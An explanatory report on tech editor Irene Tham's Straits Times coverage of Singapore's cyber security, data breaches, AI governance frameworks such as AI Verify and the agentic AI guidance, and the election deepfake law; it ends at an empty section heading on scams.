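# Irene Tham's Straits Times coverage of Singapore's AI governance and risks

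## Who is Irene Tham, and what does she write about?

Irene Tham is the tech editor of The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily newspaper, and writes columns on how technology changes society. Her subjects include cyber attacks, personal data, online scams and artificial intelligence (AI). The Singapore government writes the rules on many of these subjects and also runs some of the country's largest computer systems, so a technology reporter there spends much of her time covering the government.

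She writes news reports, in which the opinions are usually those of the people she quotes, and commentaries, in which she gives her own.

### Career and beat

Tham has covered technology since 1999. She started at the Asian arm of CNET, an American technology news site, and later spent a few years in Singapore with Fairfax Business Media, an Australian publisher, writing about technology management and business. Of her conference biographies, only the Global Inclusive Growth Summit's profile *Irene Tham* mentions the Fairfax years. She joined The Straits Times in 2007 as a technology reporter.

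She was tech editor by 2019, when the Women's Forum listed her as such in a speaker profile, *Irene Tham*. She still held the title in July 2025, when the Singapore Press Club (2025) gave her an award. None of these profiles dates the promotion, but by mid-2025 she had been tech editor for roughly six years or more. The summit's profile describes the same work without using the title. It is probably the most recent of the biographies, since it names Ziff Davis, which bought CNET in 2024, as CNET's owner.

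An editor in that post presumably influences what colleagues such as Osmond Chia, Lee Li Ying and Kenny Chee cover, but their bylined stories are poor evidence of what Tham thinks.

The 2019 profile lists her subjects as data privacy, cyber security, telecoms companies, e-payments and smart cities, which use sensors and data to run public services. It also mentions two front-page exclusives from 2018. One revealed the appointment of a company to bring a single e-payment system to 12,000 stalls in hawker centres (Singapore's public food courts), canteens and coffee shops. The other covered a trial of street lamps fitted with sensors. Both stories are about infrastructure and are fairly representative of her beat before chatbots.

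AI does not appear in that list, but her biography for TechLaw.Fest, a Singapore conference on law and technology, lists it alongside privacy, cyber security and smart cities. The biography is undated, but it describes CNET as a CBS business, which stopped being true in 2020, so AI may have been part of her beat well before the boom in generative AI. This is weak evidence, because people reuse conference biographies for years without updating them.

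The Women's Forum and TechLaw.Fest listed Tham as a speaker. A summit run by Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth published a profile of her, as did the National Press Foundation, an American organisation that trains journalists. None of the four profiles names a session or a topic. Journalists often moderate conference sessions, and organisers commonly list moderators alongside speakers, so it is unclear whether she gave her own views or questioned other people.

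Tham has won two awards relevant to her subject. The first was a Story of the Year award for her report of 8 June 2016 that public servants' work computers would lose internet access. It was an in-house award from a division of Singapore Press Holdings, which then owned The Straits Times. In July 2025 she won an award from outside the company, the Singapore Press Club's first Tech Journalism Award, which IBM sponsored.

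The Press Club's citation describes her work as a mixture of investigation and social commentary, focusing particularly on how technology can harm vulnerable people. It names two articles, neither about AI governance. One is about the "kill switch", which lets bank customers freeze their accounts in an emergency. The other warns parents that children's screen addiction will get worse as immersive technology spreads. Because a prize citation is written to praise, it is better evidence of what she covers than of how well she covers it.

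Tham described her work as a technology reporter to a colleague, Lai (2025), in *Straits Times Journalists Win Four Singapore Press Club Awards*. She said the field is one where several disciplines meet, and reporters have to put the "promises and perils" of new developments in context and explain them to everyone. She also said people wrongly imagine that technology reporters "play with cool gadgets".

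### News reports, explainers and columns

News reports describe what happened or what somebody said. Zaihan Mohamed Yusof (2026), in *Internet-enabled scams and AI pose challenges, Shanmugam says at MHA scholarship event*, covered a speech by K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security. The headline contains a strong opinion about AI and scams, and its last part attributes that opinion to the minister. Readers could easily mistake a minister's warnings for the reporter's own views when the same reporter covers that minister for years.

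A reporter still chooses the angle, whom to call for a second opinion, and how far down the story to put an awkward fact. If Tham kept returning to one kind of failure over many years, that would show what she considers newsworthy, but not what she wants done about it.

An explainer answers a question that readers might have. The author uses her own voice more than she would in a news report, because she has to decide what the problem is before she can explain it. She may also conclude that a product works badly or that a rule is unclear. Such a conclusion can fairly be called her judgement, though it may not be a recommendation.

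A signed column is the best evidence of Tham's views because she argues for a position in it. Even in a column, it helps to separate her own thesis from the views she presents in order to answer them.

The paper's section labels are only a rough guide to an article's form. Tham's screen addiction piece has a web address in the Opinion section. Her kill switch piece is filed under Singapore news, and its headline, *What does a bank's 'kill switch' kill?*, makes it look like an explainer. Lai calls it a commentary, and the description of its contents supports this. A customer had applied for the kill switch and still lost $3,000 in unauthorised transfers. Tham looked into how the money had left the account and found that Singapore had no uniform definition of a kill switch. She then argued for a review of how people top up e-wallets through Giro, Singapore's system for automatic bank payments.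 The article therefore combines reporting with advocacy.

Other writers at the paper also publish both news and opinion. The author page of Lianne Chia, an assistant Opinion editor, lists two of her articles on the scheme that gives parent volunteers priority in primary school admissions. One, in the Opinion section, discusses whether to end that priority. The other, under Singapore news, uses the loaded phrase "arms race" to describe what the scheme has become.

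So readers have to judge whether a view is Tham's from the wording rather than the section label. If she says in her own voice what a bank, company or agency ought to do, that counts as her opinion, whichever section it ran in. Statements she attributes to someone else, with words such as "the minister said", do not.

The Straits Times' *FAQ* (2026) lists opinion pieces and in-depth features among the premium content that subscribers pay for. Readers without a subscription will therefore tend to see more of Tham's news reporting than of her arguments, and may think she mostly relays what officials say.

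### The agencies and the privacy law

A handful of public bodies turn up again and again in Singapore's technology news.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information sets policy on digital technology and the media. Until 2024 it was called the Ministry of Communications and Information, and older articles use that name. Josephine Teo was the minister before and after the change.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) produces much of Singapore's guidance on AI, including AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems. The agency is also responsible for developing the technology industry.

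The Personal Data Protection Commission enforces the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA), a 2012 law that governs how private organisations in Singapore collect, use and look after personal data. If a shop or bank leaks customer records, the commission can investigate and issue directions. The Act does not apply to leaks by ministries because it exempts public agencies, which follow separate government rules.

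The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) oversees national cyber defence. David Koh, its founding chief executive, was also the country's first Commissioner of Cybersecurity, according to his *Moderator* page on SICW's site. The commissioner has legal authority to investigate cyber threats and incidents, so that an attack does not interrupt essential services.

These bodies overlap. Koh held a senior post at the ministry while running CSA. According to the speaker list for *ATxAI*, IMDA's conference on AI governance in May 2024, Denise Wong was an assistant chief executive at IMDA, responsible for promoting industry's adoption of AI and developing AI governance. Wong also oversaw enforcement of the PDPA as deputy commissioner for data protection.

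This has advantages in a small country, since the people who write the guidance know the companies that have to follow it. But it also means that one official may be responsible both for encouraging a technology and for policing part of how companies use it. A reporter who wants an independent view of an AI policy therefore has to go outside the agencies, to academics, lawyers, companies or people a system has harmed.

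### Who owns and pays for the newspaper

The Straits Times was first published on 15 July 1845, more than a century before Singapore became a state, as the *Straits Times and Singapore Journal of Commerce* (Hoe, 2026, *What You Didn't Know About the Straits Times*). Singapore Press Holdings, a listed company, owned it for decades. In December 2021 the company transferred its newspapers to SPH Media Trust, a not-for-profit company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders.

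The new owner, which employs Tham, still earns money from readers and advertisers but also receives public funds. In February 2022 Teo, the minister responsible for the policies that Tham's desk covers, told Parliament that the government would give the owner up to S$180 million a year over five years.

The government justifies the money as a way to maintain trust in the news. At the July 2025 awards night, Teo spoke about the state's role in supporting public service media so that the public does not lose that trust, according to the Singapore Press Club's summary of the coverage. Teo also warned against letting rogue actors dominate the country's media. On this view, reliable local reporting is a public good that the market has stopped paying for, and less reliable sources will replace it if it shrinks.

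Prime Minister Lawrence Wong described the commercial side of the problem in a speech, *PM Lawrence Wong at The Straits Times' 180th Anniversary Dinner*. Wong admitted to getting news from Substack, podcasts and YouTube as well as from The Straits Times, and told the paper that "your competition is global". Wong saw deep and consistent coverage of Singapore and Southeast Asia as the paper's main strength. That fits the case for a subsidy quite well, because a popular podcaster in New York has no reason to investigate local stories such as how a frozen bank account in Singapore lost $3,000.

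The opposing argument is that a newspaper will be less critical of a government it depends on. The media scholar Cherian George, a former Straits Times journalist, made a structural version of this argument in *Freedom from the Press* (2012), writing that Singapore's leaders had found a way to control newspapers without owning them. A 1974 law created special management shares in newspaper companies, with extra votes on hiring and firing, and gave the government a say over who could hold them. With reliable people running the newspapers, the state seldom needed to use open force against journalists, because editors learned where the limits were.

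George wrote that book a decade before the subsidy, so it cannot be evidence of the subsidy's effects. But its reasoning applies to the subsidy too. A publisher that relies on a government grant has one more reason to avoid a quarrel with the government, even if no official ever contacts the newsroom.

The two sides disagree about how government funding affects editorial decisions, and knowing the size of the grant doesn't settle that. It would help to know who appoints the editors, what conditions come with the funds, and whether the paper has published stories that the government would have preferred to keep quiet. Officials' own language gives critics some support. In *Singapore Press Club Awards Night 2026 Opening Address*, Indranee Rajah (2026) chose trust, the media's role in nation-building, and expertise as her themes for an audience of journalists. The first two can conflict, since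 a story that embarrasses a ministry may well increase readers' trust in the newspaper while the ministry sees nothing constructive in it.

None of this reveals Tham's own opinions about the government or anything else. Journalists at subsidised newspapers hold varied views, and structural pressure on a publisher may or may not affect a particular journalist's work. Her articles are better evidence. The kill switch commentary shows that the paper will print her criticism of a payment arrangement and her call for a review. Direct criticism of a ministry or its minister would be a harder test of the paper's independence.

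## What has she reported and argued about cyber attacks and personal data?

Tham has written about cyber attacks and personal data mainly as a news reporter. She argues more openly in a November 2026 news analysis of a series of data breaches.

### Separating work computers from the internet

In her award-winning report of 8 June 2016, *Singapore public servants' computers to have no Internet access next year*, Tham (2016) wrote that all public servants' work computers, about 100,000 in total, would lose internet access in May 2017. She wrote that the aim was to prevent leaks from work email and shared documents. A memo about the change was still going out to ministries and agencies when the story ran. The Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), a forerunner of IMDA, was leading the project and had started trials on some of its own staff in April.

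The plan put web browsing and the government's internal network on separate machines. Staff could still browse on dedicated terminals or on their own phones and tablets, which had no access to government email. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong explained in *PM Lee Hsien Loong* (Yong and Tham, 2016) that email would still pass in and out of the internal network after scanning.

Four days after her exclusive, Tham described the attack route in *One wrong click, and hacker is in*. A hacker sends an employee a link or an attachment. If the employee opens it, malicious software installs itself on the computer, spreads across the network and contacts the hacker's server for instructions. David Koh, the head of CSA, said a firewall could filter out at most half of such software because it works well only against known programs. Sixteen attacks had got past the government's firewalls in the previous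 year, though he said they did no damage.

On a computer without web access, a malicious link won't open, and malware that does get in has no easy way to send files out. Attachments can still arrive by email, so separation makes attacks harder but still possible. Tham also reported two other weaknesses. Isolated computers still need software updates, and a visitor can plug in an infected USB drive. She called the choice between isolation and newer detection tools "simply a design choice", but the next sentence of her article quotes a security company's strategist, so it is unclear whether that judgement is hers or the strategist's.

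In her first article, Tham noted that even banks, telecoms companies and casinos rarely cut off every work terminal from the internet. The next day she collected reactions from experts and staff. A policy analyst expected looking up academic papers to be "a hassle", and an operations officer said a separate terminal would add to an already stretched schedule. Basskaran Nair, a public policy academic, supported rethinking who needs to browse at work but wanted exceptions for officers whose jobs depended on it. George Chang of the security company Fortinet said existing access controls could already limit what each employee received.

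Bryce Boland of FireEye, another security company, told Tham that only the highest-security networks, such as those in defence and utilities, worked this way. He also told the newspaper TODAY that the measure would make common malware harder to use against the government. The experts therefore disagreed more about whether the whole public service needed separation than about whether it would work.

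The IDA confirmed the plan the same day, as the Philippine Inquirer's *Singapore blocking Internet access on government computers* (2016) reported. The news site Rappler described a huge backlash. Alfred Siew, a former technology correspondent at The Straits Times, called the plan puzzling in the headline of his article, *Puzzling to cut Internet access from public servants in Singapore* (2016).

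Officials objected to the story's wording more than to its substance. Martino Tan (2016) reports in *IDA says S'pore "public officers can still surf online* that they complained the article "gave the impression of an Internet cut-off". Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the Smart Nation programme, said that "segregation is not the same as cutting off access". The complaint has some merit, since Tham wrote of an "Internet blockade", but her article also said that staff could browse on other devices. A clearer fault is that the article's opening sentence covered all public servants, and it quoted a teacher on how much he used the web at work. The education ministry then confirmed that the measure would not affect teachers.

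Lee admitted that the government may not have explained the measure well enough, but called the measure "absolutely necessary" despite the loss of productivity. When Parliament discussed it in July, two MPs asked whether ministers had considered "more elegant solutions". Tham reported that Yaacob Ibrahim, the minister for communications, said they had considered other solutions "but did not elaborate". Yaacob also said that ministries that had separated their systems years earlier were no less effective, but he cited no measurement of their work.

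### The SingHealth breach

In 2018, hackers stole the personal details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, Singapore's largest public healthcare group. They also took the outpatient prescription records of 160,000 of those patients, including Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister. Tham co-wrote the newspaper's report on the announcement of the breach, *Hackers specifically and repeatedly targeted data on Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong* (Au Yong and Tham, 2018).

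The government appointed a Committee of Inquiry under a retired judge, Richard Magnus, which published its report in January 2019. In *Probe report on SingHealth data breach points to basic failings*, Tham (2019) described ordinary mistakes before turning to the attackers' skill. She reported that staff had fallen for phishing messages, administrators had weak passwords, and nobody had applied a patch that could have stopped the hacking.

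The intrusion began on 23 August 2017, according to the committee's report, as quoted in *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (barnoldlaw, 2019). The attackers reached the patient database from servers at Singapore General Hospital, through a temporary link for moving the database to a new system that nobody had shut down afterwards. A flaw in the records software probably gave them the login details for the database. They copied data from 27 June to 4 July 2018, and on 19 July they returned through another compromised server while investigators were still working on the first intrusion.

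Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), the public healthcare sector's technology agency, ran SingHealth's computers. Several of its junior staff noticed and reported suspicious activity. A security manager misunderstood what counted as an incident and delayed telling his superiors because he feared more pressure on his team. The officer who should have decided whether to alert senior management left the decision to the manager.

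The committee believed the attackers were probably state-sponsored, but concluded that trained staff could have stopped them. "The attacker was stealthy but not silent," it wrote. Tham's report gives more weight to the avoidable failures, while a companion piece by her colleague Hariz Baharudin profiles the attacker. People who read only one of the two articles could differ on whom to blame, depending on which one they read.

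Over the next week, Tham reported that IHiS had dismissed two employees, demoted a third and imposed a "significant financial penalty" on five senior managers, including its chief executive. Human resources experts told her the penalty probably meant smaller bonuses. She then reported that the Personal Data Protection Commission had fined IHiS S$750,000, the commission's largest fine up to then, and SingHealth S$250,000. SingHealth had left its cyber security entirely to IHiS, but the commission held that an organisation remains responsible for its customers' data even when it hires someone else to look after it.

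In her account of the parliamentary debate, Cedric Foo, an MP, asked about the person who "actually broke into the house". S. Iswaran, the minister in charge of cyber security, replied that the government knew who the attacker was and had taken appropriate action, but that naming the attacker might not serve the national interest. The public could therefore see how Singapore had punished the defenders but could not verify what it had done about the attacker.

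The same debate returned to the subject of her 2016 exclusive. After the breach, public healthcare had temporarily separated web browsing from its work computers, which caused difficulties in emergency care and remote consultations. The health ministry was now considering different levels of access for different jobs, and a virtual browser that would reach the web through controlled servers. This resembles the exceptions Nair had asked for in 2016. It is some evidence that a uniform ban causes more problems in certain jobs than ministers had suggested, though it doesn't show that the ban was wrong for office workers.

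The Cybersecurity Act, which Parliament passed in 2018 and widened in 2024, places duties on the owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services. CSA had designated all such systems by January 2019, according to a box by Hariz beside Tham's report. In July 2025 the government disclosed that an espionage group, UNC3886, was attacking this infrastructure, and CybersecAsia reported that new rules would require owners to tell CSA about such attacks. Tham's colleague Devaraj wrote the paper's explainer on the group, *What is UNC3886?*. CSA said in *Largest multi-agency cyber operation mounted to counter threat* that the attackers had entered parts of telecoms companies' networks, and that more than 100 defenders had spent over eleven months containing them.

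### Privacy rules for the government

The commission could fine SingHealth because the healthcare group is legally a private limited company. The PDPA exempts public agencies, so the commission could not have fined a ministry for the same failure.

The Public Sector (Governance) Act and an internal government manual on technology bind those agencies instead. PDPC's *Plan to Make Data Breach Notification Regime Mandatory* (2019) defends this arrangement on the grounds that the public sector works as a single entity and manages personal data as a common resource. Smart Nation's *Government Personal Data Protection Policies* (2021) adds that people expect agencies to deliver joined-up services but expect each company to answer separately for the data it holds.

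Hariz, not Tham, wrote The Straits Times' December 2019 commentary on the "double standards" of data protection. The government replied in MDDI's *No Two Standards For Data Protection Across Public And Private Sectors* (2019) that public officers face up to two years in jail, a S$5,000 fine or both for recklessly disclosing data or misusing it for gain. Siew responded in *Citizens need to be aware, in control of data shared with government* (2019). He accepted that one agency fining another would achieve little, but asked whether the system's manager, the agency's chief executive or the minister was accountable when an agency failed. He wanted outside experts to take part in reviews of government breaches.

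The two sides were partly talking about different things. Criminal penalties deal with individuals who misuse data, but SingHealth's patients lost their data mainly because of poor organisation, which a jail term for reckless disclosure does not obviously address. Lee (2026) reported in *Bill on sharing of citizen data passed in Parliament* that Parliament extended the public-sector law in January 2026 so that agencies can share citizens' data with outside partners such as social service agencies. More organisations may now hold data that citizens gave to the government.

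In the dispute over TraceTogether, Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing system, a promise about data conflicted with an existing law. The phone app and token recorded which other users a person had been near, but not the person's location, and deleted the records after 25 days. In June 2020 Balakrishnan said the data was "purely" for contact tracing, according to the newsletter We, The Citizens (2021).

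On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told Parliament that police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). The next day Balakrishnan (2021), in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, confirmed that section 20 of the code, which lets police order anyone to produce data, covered TraceTogether too. Tham Yuen-C (2021), a political correspondent who shares Irene Tham's surname, reported on that debate for The Straits Times in *TraceTogether data will be used with utmost restraint*.

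Police had already used the data in a murder investigation. They asked for it in May 2020, according to Techgoondu's *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (2021), and Balakrishnan said he became aware of a possible problem only in October. If the May date is right, his assurance in June was already out of date. He took "full responsibility" for the error in February 2021, as Parliament changed the law to limit police use of the data to seven categories of offence. In his speech in that debate, *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures)(Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether*, opposition leader Singh (2021) attributed the mistake to the government not realising that section 20 applied.

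A failure of coordination also led to a dispute over identity numbers. Many Singaporeans regard the number on their national registration identity card (NRIC) as private, and in 2016 Lee Hsien Loong defended internet separation by imagining a day when everyone's NRIC numbers were for sale online. On 9 December 2024 the business registry launched a portal that let anyone look up the full numbers of people in its database for free. Lee (2024) reported in *Misunderstanding of internal govt circular led to unmasking of NRIC numbers* that the registry had misread a circular from the digital ministry (MDDI). The registry's head and MDDI both apologised, but MDDI maintained that people should use the number openly as an identifier, like a name, and never as a password.

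### The data breaches of 2026

Tham herself wrote about leaked identity numbers two years after the portal dispute, in a signed news analysis titled *Why data breaches are surging in Singapore* (Tham, 2026). She listed recent breaches at the telecoms company M1, two healthcare providers, the Agency for Integrated Care and several others. The hackers had taken almost no payment details, but she argued that NRIC numbers, names, birth dates and phone numbers give criminals what they need to impersonate somebody convincingly. Her argument is consistent with the ministry's advice about passwords, because a caller who knows your identity number sounds more official even if no bank accepts it as proof of who you are.

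Tham argues in her headline that firms "owe victims more than an apology", and she dismisses the usual notification letters as "check-the-box, compliance-driven notices". Most of her argument, though, is about why the breaches happened. She names AI as a primary contributor because it has sped up the search for weaknesses in software.

She cites Google figures showing that disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited an average of 18 vulnerabilities a month over that period, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. She also cites the security company Mandiant's finding that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen to minus seven days. She takes this to mean that attackers "routinely" exploit flaws a week before anyone discloses or fixes them.

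The average cannot show what is routine. If attackers exploit one flaw 100 days before disclosure and nine others three days after it, the mean is about minus seven days, even though nine of the ten attacks came after disclosure. The rise in disclosures could also reflect defenders using AI to find flaws so that companies can repair them. The figures make it plausible that AI contributed to Singapore's breaches, but they describe worldwide trends and do not establish how any particular company lost its data.

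Tham's local example is SPH Media, her own employer. She wrote that the company had said its breach involved AI. Two days earlier, Devaraj (2026) had reported in *SPH Media hit by cyberattacks* that the company only suspected, from preliminary investigations, that the attacks could be AI-enabled. The attacks affected 9% of its database. Tham stated the company's suspicion as a fact, though to her credit she included her employer among the firms whose notices she criticised.

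Tham's argument about delayed maintenance is stronger. Many organisations postponed upgrades to save money and avoid downtime, assuming they had time to test a patch before anyone attacked. Vignesa Moorthy, who runs the internet provider ViewQwest, told her that this "old gamble no longer holds" when finding flaws is automated and cheap. Prompt patching doesn't help against attacks that come before a patch exists. In those cases, a company has to notice the intruder and contain the damage, and Tham wrote that this response must be automated to keep up.

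Officials had been urging much the same. Shanmugam had made AI for defence central to the country's new cyber security strategy, and CSA had awarded S$5.6 million to 13 local projects to build AI tools that search for threats. Teo, the digital minister, supported automated defence but warned that organisations cannot hand oversight and accountability to machines.

The day after Tham's analysis, the privacy regulator said it saw no clear link between the breaches, which appeared to be "opportunistic attacks", according to CNA's *No clear link between recent data breaches* (2026). Tham had also listed opportunistic scanning for badly configured systems among the causes, but the regulator's statement gives less support to her mention of coordinated campaigns. The regulator advised organisations to check for vulnerabilities and patch them regularly, protect login details, and encrypt sensitive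 data or store it offline. These measures may help prevent further breaches but do little for customers whose identity numbers have already leaked.

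## What has she reported and argued about AI rules, deepfakes and scams?

Tham's clearest argument on these subjects is about scams, in her commentary on bank kill switches. In her analysis of the 2026 data breaches, she discusses AI mainly as a tool for attackers. Neither article is about Singapore's AI guidance.

Other people wrote much of The Straits Times' coverage of that guidance, including news reports by Zhaki Abdullah and Kenny Chee and opinion pieces by outside lawyers. Their articles explain policies that Tham's desk covers, but they don't show whether she thinks AI rules should stay voluntary or become binding.

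### Singapore's AI guidance

Singapore has no general AI law. The government relies on voluntary guidance and existing laws, and adds binding rules only for specific harms. This approach is known as light-touch regulation.

The guidance began with the Model AI Governance Framework, which then communications minister S. Iswaran announced in Davos in January 2019. IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019) presented it as the first guidance in Asia that private companies could readily put into practice. The government invited companies to try it and comment, and promised to keep revising it. A second edition came out in 2020, which is probably why some later announcements date the framework to that year.

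In 2024 the government added a framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI*, Abdullah also reported then-Deputy Prime Minister Heng Swee Keat as saying that Singapore had led the writing of a regional guide to AI ethics and was working with Rwanda on a governance playbook for small states. The government also designated a national AI Safety Institute that year to build expertise in testing AI.

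The newest framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent might book a medical appointment on the wrong date or make an unauthorised payment. The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a Straits Times story, describes two main precautions. Organisations should limit the tools and systems each agent can access, so a coding assistant may not be given web search. They should also decide in advance when a person has to step in.

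One such moment is before an agent permanently deletes data. Another is when a delivery agent picks a route twice as long as its median distance. The long route may be harmless, but it is unusual enough to check, and software can detect it without information about why the agent chose it.

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) described the framework as a world first, but Teo, the digital minister, said it was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like". She wanted to set out the government's expectations while companies were still designing their agents. In July she said that the errors and risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

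At the same event, Hans Dekkers, who runs IBM's Asia-Pacific business, acknowledged that there was no straight answer on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. This is a problem for the framework, which says people and organisations should remain accountable through a clear division of responsibilities. If a bank adapts an agent built on another company's model and connects it to a third company's payment software, each can plausibly blame the others for a mistake. The bank can write a division of responsibility into its contracts, but voluntary guidance can't make the other companies agree to it.

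### Testing a bank's loan model with AI Verify

Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) described it as a way for companies to demonstrate responsible AI "in an objective and verifiable manner".

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the toolkit includes technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For other principles, companies go through process checks, answering questions and producing documents. The 2023 version was for models that learn from labelled examples, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "not repaid".

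For example, a bank might have a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The software tests robustness by slightly altering the applicants' data and measuring how much worse the predictions become. For explainability, it estimates how much each piece of information, such as income or existing debt, contributes to the model's predictions.

Fairness is harder because there are several ways to measure it. Suppose 80% of loan applicants in one group would repay, and 60% in another. A perfectly accurate model would approve exactly those people. It would be fair by one measure, because it would make no mistakes about either group, but unfair by another, because its approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points. To equalise the rates, the bank would have to reject some people who would repay or approve some who wouldn't. The software can calculate both measures, but somebody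 has to decide which one matters and how big a gap is acceptable.

Other questions are about how the bank uses the model, including whether a loan officer can overrule it, whether applicants know that a model assessed them, and who handles complaints. The bank answers these by pointing to records such as a written appeals procedure. That is good evidence that the procedure exists, but weaker evidence that staff follow it.

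The resulting report therefore doesn't certify that the model is safe. The bank may carry out the assessment itself, although the toolkit is also meant for outside auditors. The primer describes the toolkit as a way to verify an AI system's "claimed performance", so the results depend heavily on what the bank chose to claim. They also depend on the test data. If a recession changes who can repay, last year's results may be a poor guide to how the model performs on this year's loans.

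The companies that advised on AI Verify's design included DBS Bank, Standard Chartered, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. Their advice presumably made the tests more practical, but it also means that likely users of the tests helped shape them. Even so, a report with named measures and numbers is more useful than a bank's bare assurance that its model is fair, because a customer or journalist who sees the report can ask why the bank chose one measure over another.

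### Voluntary guidance or binding law

The government's main argument for its approach is that technology changes quickly. The Civil Service College's *Governing AI* says that Singapore may never reach "a final landing zone" and so reviews its rules regularly. Teo said similarly in The Straits Times that a government is unlikely to introduce digital regulation "in one big bang" and leave it alone for 10 or 20 years. The article cited the heavier penalties for data breaches that Parliament added to the PDPA in 2020, and the government's plan to update the Cybersecurity Act three years after it took effect.

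Both are binding laws. They support Teo's case for regulating in steps, but they also show that Singapore can revise a law fairly quickly, which weakens the argument that rules must be voluntary to stay up to date.

At Davos in 2025, the Bloomberg journalist Haslinda Amin described Singapore as "pretty relaxed" about regulating AI. Deputy prime minister Gan Kim Yong replied that it had "an elaborate code of conduct" alongside a "very light touch in terms of regulation", according to *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* in Issues in Science and Technology. The lawyer Yeong Zee Kin defended the approach in a 2024 Straits Times opinion piece, *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*, arguing that Singapore gives equal weight to AI adoption and consumer protection.

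*A Difficult Act to Maintain*, a reply to the first of those essays in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes that light touch is simply a way to stay flexible. It calls the approach "itself a political and economic settlement" that reinforces Singapore's position in the global digital economy. That description seems right, since IMDA both writes AI guidance and develops the technology industry, though it doesn't show that the policy has harmed anyone. But voluntary rules do favour companies over the people affected by their decisions. A bank that finds AI Verify inconvenient can skip it, and an applicant it turns down has no right to demand a report.

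The European Union has chosen binding law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties that begin at different times. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Act also classes most systems that judge individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and the separate duties for high-risk systems take effect later.

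IMDA has no comparable power to fine a bank for ignoring its AI frameworks, though the bank must still obey the PDPA and financial regulations. But the EU first proposed its Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and has had to fit later products into it, while IMDA could publish advice on agents without waiting for Parliament. The disagreement is partly about whether a rule that fits new technology badly is worse than sensible advice that a careless company ignores.

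Singapore's position may be shifting. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that Teo said in October 2026 that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as AI systems grow more autonomous. It also said there had been no reported cyber attack by an unsupervised AI agent on Singapore's government agencies. The study does not commit the government to anything, and the safeguards could turn out to be more guidance. But the announcement fits a principle Teo had stated a few days earlier, that safeguards and human oversight should be stronger where an AI system's actions could do more damage.

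Tham's analysis of data breaches appeared the following month, but the warning from Teo in it was about automated cyber defence, so the article seems unlikely to be her response to the October announcement.

Tham's own demands are for a review of e-wallet top-ups and better treatment of breach victims, which are narrower issues than whether to pass an AI law. Supporters of light-touch regulation could agree with both demands, since that approach allows new rules against specific harms, and so could people who want an AI law like Europe's.

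### Deepfakes in elections

Election deepfakes are one of the specific harms that Singapore has addressed with a binding law. In October 2024 Parliament banned online material that uses AI or other digital editing to show election candidates saying or doing things they did not. Teo played MPs a deepfake of herself while presenting the bill. She warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading* that anyone who found it unconvincing would soon see better ones.

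She also cited South Korea, which bans AI-generated campaign videos for 90 days before an election. Singapore's ban covers only the much shorter official election period. A fake that appears a month earlier can still influence voters, but a longer ban would restrict more political speech.

MP Louis Ng asked who could request action against a deepfake, since a candidate who benefits from a fake has little reason to report it. Teo replied that other candidates and members of the public could also ask for a review, according to The Straits Times' *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content deepfakes during elections*. Officials would give significant weight to a declaration from the person in the video, who knows best what he or she said. That is reasonable when the candidate is honest, but a dishonest candidate could use the procedure to deny an embarrassing recording that is genuine.

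The opposition Workers' Party supported the ban. In her speech on the *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill*, its MP He Ting Ru discussed a fake targeting the politician Michal Šimečka that went viral before an election in Slovakia. Political scientists mostly concluded that it did not by itself cause his defeat. She argued that even the speculation about its effect showed how dangerous such fakes are where trust in public institutions is low.

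He also questioned the exemptions for authorised news agencies. These matter to newspapers such as Tham's, which may need to show part of a fake to explain what is wrong with it. But readers can clip the fake from a news report and share it without the explanation, so the exemptions carry some risk even when journalists are careful.

The ban first applied at the 2025 general election. Chelvan and Chan (2025), in *Law banning deepfakes of candidates in place for first time in GE2025*, reported that it would also protect prospective candidates who had paid their election deposits. Two months after the vote, Teo discussed the campaign at the awards night where Tham won her technology prize. According to Marketing-Interactive, she said Singapore had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes, although a nine-day campaign had increased the risks. The law may have deterred people, but Teo's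 account is weak evidence of that because nobody knows how many deepfakes there would have been without it.

Most victims of deepfakes are not election candidates. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) describes several other laws that deal with fakes, including criminal law and an anti-harassment Act that lets victims seek protection orders and compensation. It criticises these laws as reactive because they apply only after the harm occurs. A newer law created an Online Safety Commission, due to start work on 29 June 2026, to help victims of deepfakes and of doxxing, the malicious publication of personal details. Faster help could limit a fake's spread, though victims still have to find out about it first.

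### Who pays for a scam

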